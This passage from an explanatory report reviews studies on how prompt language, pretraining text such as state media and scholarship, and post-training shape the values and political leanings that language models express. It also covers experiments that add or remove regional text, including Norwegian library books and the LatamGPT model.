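Some researchers therefore test actions directly, using dilemmas with two possible actions, one that upholds a particular value and one that sacrifices it. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a test for twelve Chinese social values, including harmony, patriotism, integrity and the rule of law.

The researchers took 200 topics for each value from reports in *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the dilemmas and their two options in Chinese. Two trained students reviewed all 19,200 dilemmas and kept the 14,400 that both approved. The team translated these into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish, with one student checking each language. This made 86,400 items across the six languages.

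Xu and colleagues tested four small open models on 2,400 dilemmas per language. The models rated, from 0 to 4, how closely the action that upheld the value resembled their own choice. The table gives the paper's average scores for four of the languages, on a larger scale where higher numbers mean stronger support.

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.02 | 93.69 | 90.18 | 89.56 |
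| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.03 | 88.97 | 91.78 | 87.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.53 | 88.52 | 87.02 | 81.69 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.55 | 88.06 | 79.55 | 91.36 |

Language made little difference to the Qwen models, which come from China, but a large difference to Mistral 7B. None of the four models supported the Chinese values most strongly in Chinese. Of the four languages, Chinese was the one in which Qwen3-8B and Mistral 7B supported those values least.

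Mistral's answers to one dilemma varied widely by language. The governor of a mountainous county must decide whether to allow resorts that would bring in money but damage wildlife habitats. The proposed option was to support the project in the name of the local government's freedom to choose its own path. Mistral gave this option a 0 in Chinese, a 2 in English, a 3 in Japanese and a 4 in Russian. Its explanation in Chinese was that economic growth shouldn't harm the environment, while its explanation in Russian emphasized freedom of decision and economic development.

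Xu and colleagues counted that option as support for freedom, so the 0 in Chinese lowered Mistral's score on that value. But the model's explanation was about protecting nature, and a person who cares a lot about freedom could easily agree with it. Dilemmas written to test one value often involve others, and the score doesn't separate their effects.

The general level of support is also hard to interpret. In most of the dilemmas, the other option puts short-term or personal gain ahead of the value, and people in many countries would reject that. The test also measures agreement with an official list of values, which may differ from the values people in China would choose. And a model that reads Chinese poorly might give erratic ratings in Chinese whatever its values, which could plausibly explain Mistral's low score.

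### Writing for, against and in between

People are more likely to ask an assistant to write a report or an article than to fill in a questionnaire, and these texts can favour one side even when they are supposed to be neutral. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) measured this on an unusually large scale. It covered 16 languages, 11 models from five countries, and 14 topics ranging from democracy and gender to public transport.

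For each of 2,464 combinations of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones, or about 74,000 passages in total. One prompt, for example, was for a news article on climate change that focused on mitigation and supported environmental policies.

For each combination, a simple classifier, similar to those in quality filters, learned to tell passages in favour from passages against. It then scored the neutral passages between −1 (like the case against) and +1 (like the case in favour). Amayuelas and colleagues call the average of these scores the neutral point. If a model's neutral articles on immigration resemble its favourable ones more closely in French than in English, its neutral point is higher in French.

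The method doesn't require translating what the models write or using an outside definition of left and right. But it compares a model's neutral passages only with that model's own arguments. If everything a model writes about immigration is favourable, including its arguments against it, the neutral point won't reveal that slant.

The neutral points varied with language. The team divided up the variance, a measure of how widely the scores are spread, and found that 88.02% of it lay among neutral passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic. The remaining 11.98% was systematic, meaning that it was associated with language, topic or model.

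| Source of variation | Share of all variance | Share of systematic variance |
|---|---|---|
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 7.43% | 62% |
| Topic alone | 3.13% | 26% |
| Anything involving the choice of model | 1.43% | 12% |

Language explains about five times as much of the systematic variance as the choice of model does, but only about 7% of the total variance. The wording of the request matters far more. The ten neutral passages in each combination came from ten prompts that asked for different kinds of text or stressed different aspects of the topic. When the team removed the randomness from five models' writing, the variation within combinations hardly changed, so it comes from the prompts and not from chance. A single article in Indonesian is therefore poor evidence of what a model tends to write in Indonesian.

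Almost all the effect of language depends on the topic, and no language was consistently more conservative or more progressive than the others. Compared with the average for each topic, neutral passages in Indonesian were the most favourable of all 16 languages on military strategy (+0.60) and the most opposed on climate change (−0.54). The widest gap was on democracy, where Arabic scored +0.71 and Japanese −0.96. These scores are on a standardised scale that can go beyond 1.

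The models shared much of this pattern. The average of ten models predicted the eleventh model's differences between languages with a correlation of 0.61, or about 0.9 after correction for random noise. The models may have learned similar things from text in each language, but the similarity could also come from the translated prompts. Amayuelas and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 translate 1,770 short phrases from English, such as "in favour of" and "environmental policies", and used the same translations for every model. If the Japanese word for "opposing" is milder than the Arabic one, that difference could affect all eleven models in the same way.

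Some of the difference between languages may come from translation. Swapping one phrase for a near-synonym in the same language, such as "about" for "concerning", moved the neutral point by 0.163 on average, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. Translation would therefore need to matter considerably more than the choice of synonyms to explain the whole language effect, but it could explain a substantial part. Other models also flagged 124 of the translated phrases as doubtful, with more in Swahili than in any other language. A second, independent translation would be the best test.

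Some of the results look odd if the differences reflect culture. Amayuelas and colleagues expected language to matter more for subjects such as religion and gender than for practical ones such as healthcare, but found no significant difference between the two groups. One of the larger gaps was between Chinese and Portuguese on public transport. Spanish and Russian had the most similar patterns across all topics.

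The researchers also compared the neutral points with World Values Survey data for speakers of each language. They found suitable survey questions for 11 of the 14 topics, and none of these showed a correlation distinguishable from chance. With only 16 languages, the test could easily miss a real link. The study is good evidence that the language of a prompt changes what models write, but it gives no sign that the changes follow the values of the language's speakers.

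Human ratings agreed only roughly with the software's scores. Three people rated passages in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian. For individual passages, their ratings correlated with the software's scores at 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between the two people who rated the English passages. The correlation was higher for averages over a whole topic, at 0.51 to 0.77, and the study's conclusions are based on averages. Nobody checked the scores in the other twelve languages, which include Indonesian, Arabic and Chinese.

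### A profile that many languages share

Other studies find that models change little from one language to another. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared the ordinary answers of 21 models with the preferences of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The work was part of Meta's Community Alignment project, which also produced a public dataset of people's preferences among model answers.

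Zhang and colleagues used two scales that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress personal autonomy. If someone writes that they are struggling with a loss, a traditional answer might mention the support of their faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time. A farmer who puts a secure harvest first would probably fall nearer the survival end.

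For each of 20 everyday requests, written in their own language, the participants chose the answer they liked best from several options. In every country their preferences varied widely, with the average close to the middle of both scales. The models answered the same requests in their own words, and GPT-4o rated each answer on the scales. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expressive side, in a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences.

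The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly. In Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional and survival values. This is a real difference between languages, although GPT-4o may have contributed to it. Its accuracy on answers that people had already labelled ranged from 80% to 91%, depending on the language and the scale.

The models leaned this way by default but could express other values when asked. On average, 15% of sets of four ordinary answers to the same request included a traditional answer, and 30% included one that reflected survival values. When Zhang and colleagues asked for four answers representing diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

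Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, found few differences between the values models expressed in English and in Chinese. They had two American and two Chinese models agree or disagree with statements from an online debating site, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". They scored the answers on six cultural dimensions defined by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, including individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Most of the 24 comparisons between the two languages showed no significant difference. One exception was GPT-4.1, which put more weight on the long term in Chinese (0.64 on a scale from −2 to +2) than in English (0.18).

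The lack of significant differences is weak evidence that the values are the same, because the results for some dimensions were based on very few statements. Only 24, for instance, concerned long-term thinking. The team also used Google Translate for the Chinese versions and didn't have a Chinese speaker check them.

Negru and colleagues conclude that models reflect the country where their developers are based. On the statements where the American and Chinese models disagreed, the differences resembled those between Americans and Chinese people in Hofstede's surveys. But selecting only those statements makes the contrast look larger, and the American models answered in English while the Chinese models answered in Chinese, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the developer from that of the language. When the researchers used all the statements, Qwen's answers fitted the Chinese survey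 results well, but DeepSeek's differed from them on three dimensions.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the small effect of model choice in *Clash of Languages*. Two models could express quite different views, and their neutral passages could still fall at the same point between each model's own arguments for and against.

In a separate part of that study, Amayuelas and colleagues tested for a lean in one direction by having a language model judge whether each of the 11 models had put equal effort into the cases for and against a position. The judge rated 14.5% of 12,318 pairs uneven, and these favoured the supporting side 11.5 times as often as the opposing side. All 11 models were least balanced on gender, immigration and climate change. In every language, the models also hedged more when they argued against a position. Another judge rated only about 3% of a smaller sample uneven,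 so the size of the problem is uncertain, but both judges' ratings leaned the same way.

Wightman and colleagues put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The models' answers were closer to those of people with higher incomes and more education, and to those of people in the more Western countries.

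A person's country predicted how close their values were to the models' about as well as 15 other characteristics combined, including age, education, income and religion. Using country and these characteristics together gave much better predictions than using either alone. A model can therefore match a country's average while matching many of its people poorly. For example, a model might fit the average Indonesian fairly well because its values are close to those of educated people in Jakarta, but fit farmers in Kalimantan poorly.

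This study used only English prompts, so it can't show whether the same people are closest to the models in other languages. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the secular and self-expressive lean persists, more weakly, in French, Italian and Portuguese, but they make it doubtful for Hindi. There is very little comparable evidence for Indonesian, Arabic or Swahili.

An assistant may well express somewhat different values when asked a question in one of those languages than when asked in English. Its answer may be closer to local opinion than the English one on some topics and further from it on others. Naming the country is probably a better way to get an answer that takes local priorities into account, though the assistant may then rely on a stereotype.

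## Can differences in values be traced to missing scholarship?

Nobody has yet traced a difference in a model's values to missing scholarship. Experiments show that training text can change the opinions a model expresses, but they used state media, partisan writing and encyclopedia articles. Post-training and ordinary web text can also change those opinions.

### The argument for a link

Researchers have to decide what to measure. An agronomist can judge a rice variety by its average yield or by how often the crop fails. An economist can judge a land reform by income per person or by how many families keep their land. Legal scholars treat some questions about marriage or inheritance as settled and argue over others.

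A model trained mostly on one country's research may learn to define a good result by that country's usual measures. If yield is the usual measure for rice, the model could recommend the higher-yielding variety without appearing to make a value judgment, and a farmer would have no reason to suspect that it had made one.

Several writers make parts of this argument. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) comes close to describing the mechanism when it argues that models favour scientific paradigms tied to institutions in rich countries, and that this can affect how they define terms and relate concepts. The essay in Aeon argues that chatbots seem neutral when they are not. This matters more because, according to the essay, about half of ChatGPT queries are requests for practical guidance or information.

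Philosophers use the term epistemic injustice for wrongs done to people as knowers, such as ignoring what they know. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) applies the idea to language models and calls for fairer representation among those who collect and own training data. *Generative artificial intelligence and the marginalization of minoritized knowledges in higher education* (2026) also describes a feedback loop in which biased models fill the web with text that later models learn from. Its main example is an image generator that left out or marginalised non-Western traditions when asked to illustrate anthropological concepts. The paper assumes text models behave the same way.

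*Insidious by Design* (2026) put the same questions about "development" to four text models, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot, and concluded that their answers reproduced Western-centric ways of thinking. This was a small exploratory study of what the models wrote, so it can't show whether training text was responsible or, if it was, which text.

### State media in the training data

The best evidence that training text affects political opinions comes from *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026). They collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 news articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They searched for long passages from them in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl.

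About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so most of this text had spread elsewhere on the web. Commercial models could also complete between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive phrases from state media, which suggests that their developers had trained on it too.

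To test the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues further pretrained versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents. The first set contained scripted news, the second contained other state-controlled news on similar topics and from similar dates, and the third was a random sample of the rest of CulturaX. They then gave each version standard post-training in English.

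After Llama 2 was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on random web text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. After 64,000 documents, the model trained on random text still called China an autocracy, while the one trained on scripted news called it a democracy. Llama 2's original training included little Chinese, so the same number of articles would probably have less effect on a model already trained on a lot of it.

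Waight and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the answers in a single language, without knowing which prompt each answer came from. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt about half the time, which suggests that translation alone didn't make the answers sound more favourable.

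The pattern also appears outside China. Across 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language, models' responses tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English when the country's media were less free. This result is a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that each of their studies has other possible explanations.

They expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a lot of text, repeats the same key phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in the corpus and used mainly in one country. Regional scholarship often meets the last condition but rarely the first two, because scholars write far less than state news agencies and are supposed to disagree with one another. A smaller study by the same team, covering vaccine schedules in over 59 countries, suggests that public health institutions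 can also influence models. Their work is closer to scholarship than state news is, but the study concerns facts rather than values.

Missing scholarship could still affect models' values by giving other sources more influence. State news is often free to read, while the database CNKI charges for Chinese research. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. More scholarship would lower that share. However, scholars may work under the same political restrictions as journalists, so their research might not add different views.

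### Training on partisan text and encyclopedias

An earlier experiment shows that the kind of text a model is trained on matters as well as the text's politics. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further pretrained two models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of similar size. Each collection contained left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from either news outlets or the discussion site Reddit. They then scored the models' responses to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, whose social scale runs from −10 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

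The models generally moved in the direction of their new text. RoBERTa moved furthest after training on left-wing Reddit posts, from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale. Most shifts were much smaller, and training for longer on more data didn't push the model to the extremes. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news moved it by 0.64. If edited news has less effect than Reddit posts, journal articles may have even less, since they seldom state political opinions openly.

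A newer experiment trained models on reference works, which are closer to scholarship. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. They matched 52,304 articles between the two, so the copies were trained on different accounts of the same subjects. Each copy then debated simulated users with different political views, and other models judged whether it had accepted the users' arguments.

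The copy trained on Wikipedia accepted arguments from left-wing users 13.1 percentage points more often than arguments from right-wing users. The copy trained on Grokipedia accepted arguments from left-wing users 1.2 points less often than those from right-wing users. In a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the gap was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and 0.1 with Grokipedia. A model's political leaning can therefore depend on which account of a subject it is trained on, even when both accounts are written as reference text.

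Both experiments trained the models on concentrated political text after their original pretraining. Regional scholarship would normally be a tiny part of the training data, and most of it has little to do with politics. The experiments also tested the effect of adding text, while the argument about scholarship concerns text that is missing.

### Political content in ordinary corpora

Researchers can also look for political opinions in the corpora that developers use to train models. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled English documents from the training data of three open model families and used language models to classify them. The table shows some of the results.

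| Training data | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

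The post-training data contained less political text than the pretraining data, but that text leaned further left.

Ceron and colleagues also measured support for eight policies, such as a larger welfare state and tighter limits on migration. They calculated a stance for each policy:

stance = (documents in favour − documents against) / (documents in favour + documents against)

If 70 documents support a policy and 30 oppose it, the stance score is (70 − 30) / 100 = 0.4. The researchers compared these stance scores with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting guides. The average correlation between a model's answers and the stance scores of its training data was 0.88.

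This doesn't show that the data caused the models' opinions. The correlation is based on only eight policies, and the pretraining corpora resembled one another even more closely, with an average correlation of 0.96. A model would therefore match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own.

That similarity also makes it harder to single out scholarship as the cause. The Pile includes large collections of research papers, while RefinedWeb consists of web pages, yet both lean the same way on all eight policies. So an English corpus can apparently lean this way without a large share of academic text. But many of the papers in the Pile are about medicine or physics, so they may contain little about welfare or migration. The audit also left out text in other languages, so it can't show whether the positions in Indonesian or Arabic research differ from those in English research.

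### When a model's values form

If post-training creates a model's values, missing pretraining text matters much less. Bladon and Bent (2026) tested this in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* by comparing seven open models before and after post-training. They asked each model which of two countries had acted more justifiably in events such as border clashes, and swapped the countries' roles to cancel out any effect of their order.

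The study measured bias in log-odds, where 0 is neutral and positive numbers favour China. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored −0.15 before post-training and 2.91 afterwards, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Six of the seven models moved in the direction associated with their developer's country or region, although that could easily be chance. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

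Qwen's pretraining data contained a lot of Chinese, so its neutral score before post-training is evidence that a model's opinions don't simply follow from its training data. But the model may have had a bias that the test didn't bring out, as Bladon and Bent acknowledge. Post-training may also create some opinions and only strengthen others. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3 leaned the same way on most policies before post-training as after it.

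In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested models throughout post-training on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. They found that the example answers used in training had the largest effect on the models' responses. One set came from real conversations with GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. Training on it raised a small Llama 3 model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on a different set hardly changed neutrality and made the model more supportive of immigration.

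Training on preferences between answers usually had less effect, though one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. In the datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used, the preferred and rejected answers tended to differ in style rather than opinion. When the researchers built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, preference training could change the models' opinions much more. Raters' preferences are therefore a plausible cause of a model's values, but mainly when they choose between answers that express different values.

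Post-training also builds on what a model has already learned. Developers often train a reward model to score an assistant's answers, usually starting from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares ten reward models based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Among one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model based on Gemma scored "Love" highest and one based on Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

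Christian and colleagues found a similar difference in versions of Gemma and Llama that had received only pretraining. Pretraining's influence on values can thus last through later training meant to reflect human preferences. But Meta and Google used different corpora and training methods, so the comparison can't identify which text, if any, caused the difference.

Other studies support a role for both pretraining and post-training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined seven pretrained models and found that each already represented five moral themes, including loyalty and authority, as distinct patterns in its internal calculations. Post-training rearranged these patterns but didn't create them. This shows that the models could recognise moral language, but it doesn't show that they favoured any particular morality.

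*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) examined compassion for animals, a value that researchers had instilled late in pretraining. Later training to be helpful weakened it, while training on code preserved it, and this difference appeared in every language tested. Even if a scholarly tradition shaped a pretrained model's values, post-training might weaken some of them.

Developers can also change a model's opinions directly. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI acknowledged a change to Grok's software that had steered the chatbot towards a specific political topic. Nobody could find the cause of such behaviour by examining the pretraining corpus.

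### Why a shared pattern doesn't point to scholarship

Amayuelas and colleagues found that models from different developers changed in similar ways when the prompt language changed. Two studies of Chinese politics found something similar. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports that 15.98% of answers to Chinese prompts described events in line with the Chinese state's position, compared with 5.85% for English prompts. The increase was similar across model families. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found that switching to Mandarin changed answers about as much as the model's country of origin did.

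Common web data would explain this well, because many developers start from the same crawls. But those crawls contain news, forums, government websites and religious texts as well as research. A language with little scholarship in a corpus usually has less of everything else too, so comparing languages can't separate the effect of missing scholarship from the effect of other missing text. Developers may also share post-training material, such as the GPT-3.5 conversations that Bhatia and colleagues used.

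*Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested models on Russian disinformation and found that changing the language changed their answers, but not always in the direction expected from the politics of their main training language.

News is more common than research on the web, but filtering can reverse that. *Organize the Web* (2025) classified 9.0% of a web corpus as news articles and 2.7% as academic writing. After selection with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, news fell to 6.7% and academic writing rose to 9.7%. English scholarship may therefore have more influence than its share of the web suggests, which makes a link between missing scholarship and differences in values somewhat more plausible.

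### Studies that come close

The link between missing scholarship and values is a hypothesis, because no published study appears to have changed only the amount of scholarly text in a model's training data and then measured the model's values.

*RegMix* (2024) used part of the design needed to answer this question by training models on different mixtures of text. In one group of eight models, the share of arXiv papers ranged from 5% to 24%. But the shares of web pages, books and legal documents also changed, and the researchers measured performance on standard tests rather than values. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measured whether four commercial models changed their stated beliefs after reading one of 14 texts, including works by John Rawls, Amartya Sen and Edmund Burke. The models read these texts in a prompt, which is very different from learning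 from them during pretraining.

Missing scholarship probably doesn't have a large effect on models' values. A research finding may appear in only one article, but people express their values in news stories, sermons, novels and online arguments. A model could learn a good deal about Indonesian attitudes to family without reading any Indonesian sociology. Regional scholars also don't necessarily share their neighbours' values. Wightman and colleagues found that models' values are already closer to those of more educated people, and adding scholarship might strengthen that tendency.

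Missing scholarship is a more plausible cause of differences in values on specialised questions, where research may be much of what anyone has written. Indonesian legal scholars may weigh customary law differently from foreign experts on land rights. That difference might show up in answers about how heirs should divide a rice field, but it wouldn't show up in answers to a survey question about the importance of family.

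## What happens when the missing text is put back?

Adding regional text to a model's training usually helps, but so far it has improved the model's command of the language more than its knowledge of the region. The best evidence comes from ablations, in which researchers train matching models with and without some of the text. The main ablations used library books, newspapers, PDFs of every kind or ordinary websites, and none added only scholarship.

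### Norway's library books and newspapers

The National Library of Norway has digitised almost all books in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers. In late 2023, organisations representing publishers demanded compensation if developers trained language models on their material. The government then asked the library for evidence on what that material contributes to a model. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

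Researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on two corpora. The smaller had 40.1 billion words of web pages, official documents, computer code and older books, and the larger had 82.1 billion words, including 27.2 billion from protected books and newspapers. They trained some models from scratch and others starting from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. The table shows scores out of 100 on two of the nine skills tested, and the sum for all nine.

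| Model | World knowledge | Norwegian language | All nine skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, without protected text | 41.1 | 38.3 | 414.0 |
| From scratch, with protected text | 43.4 | 47.6 | 441.8 |
| Started from Mistral, without protected text | 53.3 | 49.5 | 480.3 |
| Started from Mistral, with protected text | 51.5 | 48.5 | 483.0 |
| Mistral with no further training | 58.9 | 31.5 | 448.0 |

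For the models trained from scratch, the larger corpus raised the total score by 6.7%. The Norwegian language score, which covers grammar, commas and idioms, rose by 9.3 points, and the world knowledge score rose by 2.3 points.

The protected text may not account for the whole gain. About 15 billion of the 42 billion extra words were other material, such as more web pages and code. Both models also trained on the same number of tokens, which meant about three passes through the smaller corpus and two through the larger one, so some of the gain could come from less repetition.

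For the models that started from Mistral, the gain almost disappeared, and world knowledge fell slightly. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that these models had already learned from so much text that more made little difference, or that Mistral's original corpus contained similar material. Mistral also scored higher on world knowledge before this training. A model can lose old abilities as it learns from new text, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

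The closest thing to scholarship in the experiment was a set of about 360,000 nonfiction books, which presumably also includes many memoirs and cookbooks. The researchers used these books to further train the model they had built from scratch without protected text. Its total score rose by 3.2% and its Norwegian improved a lot, but its world knowledge score stayed at 41.1. Training on newspapers raised the total score by 6.4%, while training on fiction lowered it by 1.4%.

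The nonfiction may have contained new information that the experiment didn't detect. The world knowledge score came from two sets of general questions, which would rarely cover a fact found in only one book. The extra training was also so short that it would have included each book only a few times. However, the starting model didn't get the same amount of extra training on its old corpus, so the experiment can't separate the value of the books from the value of more training.

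Post-training narrowed the difference further. After the researchers trained the from-scratch models on nearly 5,000 example instructions and answers, the total gain from the protected text fell from 27.9 points to 13.0.

### A model adapted to Latin America

LatamGPT is a much larger attempt to add regional text. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, leads the project, which involves about 60 institutions from 15 countries, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT* reports that universities and libraries were among those that supplied text. The team trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on about 300 billion more tokens, many of them from the region.

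CENIA released the model in June 2026 without any test results, so a researcher, vgaraujov, tested it independently. The table shows the main scores from *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, which reports the results. CHOCLO and Trueque are CENIA's own tests of knowledge about Latin America, and MMLU-ProX consists of general academic questions. All the questions were in Spanish.

| Test | LatamGPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
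|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO, 104,847 questions | 39.5% | 37.6% | 31.3% | 27.1% |
| Trueque, 500 questions | 54.2% | 51.6% | 67.0% | 46.0% |
| MMLU-ProX, 11,759 questions | 45.8% | 61.5% | 82.9% | 77.8% |

The fairest comparison is with Llama, because LatamGPT started from the same pretrained model. With the regional text added, LatamGPT scored 1.9 percentage points higher on CHOCLO. CHOCLO has so many questions that this difference is unlikely to be sampling error, but the two models also had different post-training, which could account for it. On Trueque, the gain of 2.6 points amounts to 13 questions and may be due to chance.

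vgaraujov argues that the newer Gemma and Qwen models did worse on CHOCLO because the facts were never in their training data. The scores don't establish that. Llama did almost as well as LatamGPT without the regional corpus. Both have more than twice as many parameters as the other two, and larger models generally remember more obscure facts. Gemma's clear win on Trueque is also hard to explain if it had never been trained on much Latin American material.

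But general ability dropped sharply, and CENIA's model scored nearly 16 points below Llama on the academic questions. Catastrophic forgetting is the likely cause, but CENIA hasn't released the version from before post-training, so outsiders can't tell which stage caused the drop.

Other regional models don't automatically do better. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) reports that PatagonIA, which specialises in Chilean Spanish, didn't outperform medium-sized general models on questions about Latin American culture.

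Brookings' *Latam GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* argues that a model adapted from an existing one inherits that model's cultural biases and even its way of splitting words into tokens. If so, adding regional text late is a poor test of what the text would have done if included from the start. The Norwegian results also suggest this, since the protected text helped much more in models trained from scratch.

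### What PDFs add

Hugging Face tested the PDFs it had recovered from Common Crawl by training models with 1.67 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens from different English corpora. A suitable mixture of PDFs and filtered web pages beat Nemotron-CC v2, the strongest web corpus in the comparison. Adding PDFs selected for educational value gave the best results.

The team also trained models in other languages on 99 billion tokens each. PDFs gave better results than FineWeb2's web pages in French, Chinese and Arabic, but not in Russian. Developers who ignored PDFs therefore seem to have missed useful text in several languages. The useful text may not have been research, since PDFs also include laws, manuals and company reports. One of the biggest sources in the English part was a website with hundreds of thousands of horse-racing records.

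Another result suggests why the value of research is hard to detect. Hugging Face compared a scoring prompt that gave top marks to advanced academic work with the usual school-level prompt, which worked much better. Selecting text with the academic prompt was barely better than not selecting at all, and a stricter cut-off made the models worse. The team suggests this may be because none of its tests required graduate-level or expert knowledge. A developer who relies on such tests could conclude that specialist papers are nearly worthless, whatever they contain.

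### When websites withdraw

Researchers can also remove text. For *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took FineWeb-Edu, an English corpus filtered for text useful in school teaching, and removed every website that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025. These sites held 8% of the tokens. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens from either the original or the reduced corpus.

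The average score on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning was 42.5% with the blocked websites and 42.8% without them. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, another 4% of the tokens, the average was 42.6%.

Copying explains much of this. Fan and colleagues found that removing the New York Times website cut the number of documents sharing long passages with its articles by only about a quarter, often because other sites had republished them. The model trained without the blocked websites correctly answered 27.5% of 1,000 questions drawn from those articles, compared with 28.9% for the model trained with them, though a gap that small could be chance.

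Medicine was the main exception. The researchers took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the blocked websites, and continued its training with or without the major medical ones. Adding them raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on questions about public health and science from 44.5% to 46.9%. In a smaller run, the medical websites didn't improve the biomedical score.

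This experiment used only English text. If the journal that published the Kalimantan article withdrew from the corpus, scores on a general knowledge test would almost certainly stay the same, but the corpus could lose the warning about deep peat entirely.

*Apertus* (2025) describes putting this kind of removal into practice in many languages. The developers took out websites that had blocked popular AI crawlers, even when Common Crawl had copied the pages before the block. English lost more tokens than the other languages did, so opt-outs may threaten regional scholarship less than the language filters that remove it wholesale, at least for now.

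### Training on translations

Machine translation could put research back in two ways. Translating Indonesian papers into English would get them past an English-only filter. Translating English papers into Indonesian would give a model more formal Indonesian to learn from, but the findings would still come from English-language research. A developer who did only the second could report a corpus with plenty of scientific text in Indonesian and still have nothing from Indonesian field trials.

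Translation is cheap enough to use on a huge scale, but it loses a good deal. In Stanford's *How AI is leaving non-English speakers behind*, the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo describes a study of Vietnamese in which many of the baselines Koyejo's team examined relied on automatic translation and often failed. The phrases made sense word by word but were unnatural in Vietnamese and culturally wrong. Koyejo thinks translation can be a good way to start but is unlikely to solve the problem.

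Translation may distort journal articles less than conversation, because scientific writing is formal in most languages and a crop yield means much the same everywhere. Law and local history are harder to translate. Indonesian land law recognises *hak ulayat*, the rights that a customary community holds over its territory. A program might translate this as "communal land rights", and the reader would lose the connection to the customary law that decides who belongs to the community. If the program chose a different English phrase in the next paper, a model would be less likely to learn that both papers concern the same institution, which matters when there are only a few papers to learn from. Keeping the Indonesian term beside the translation would avoid some of these problems.

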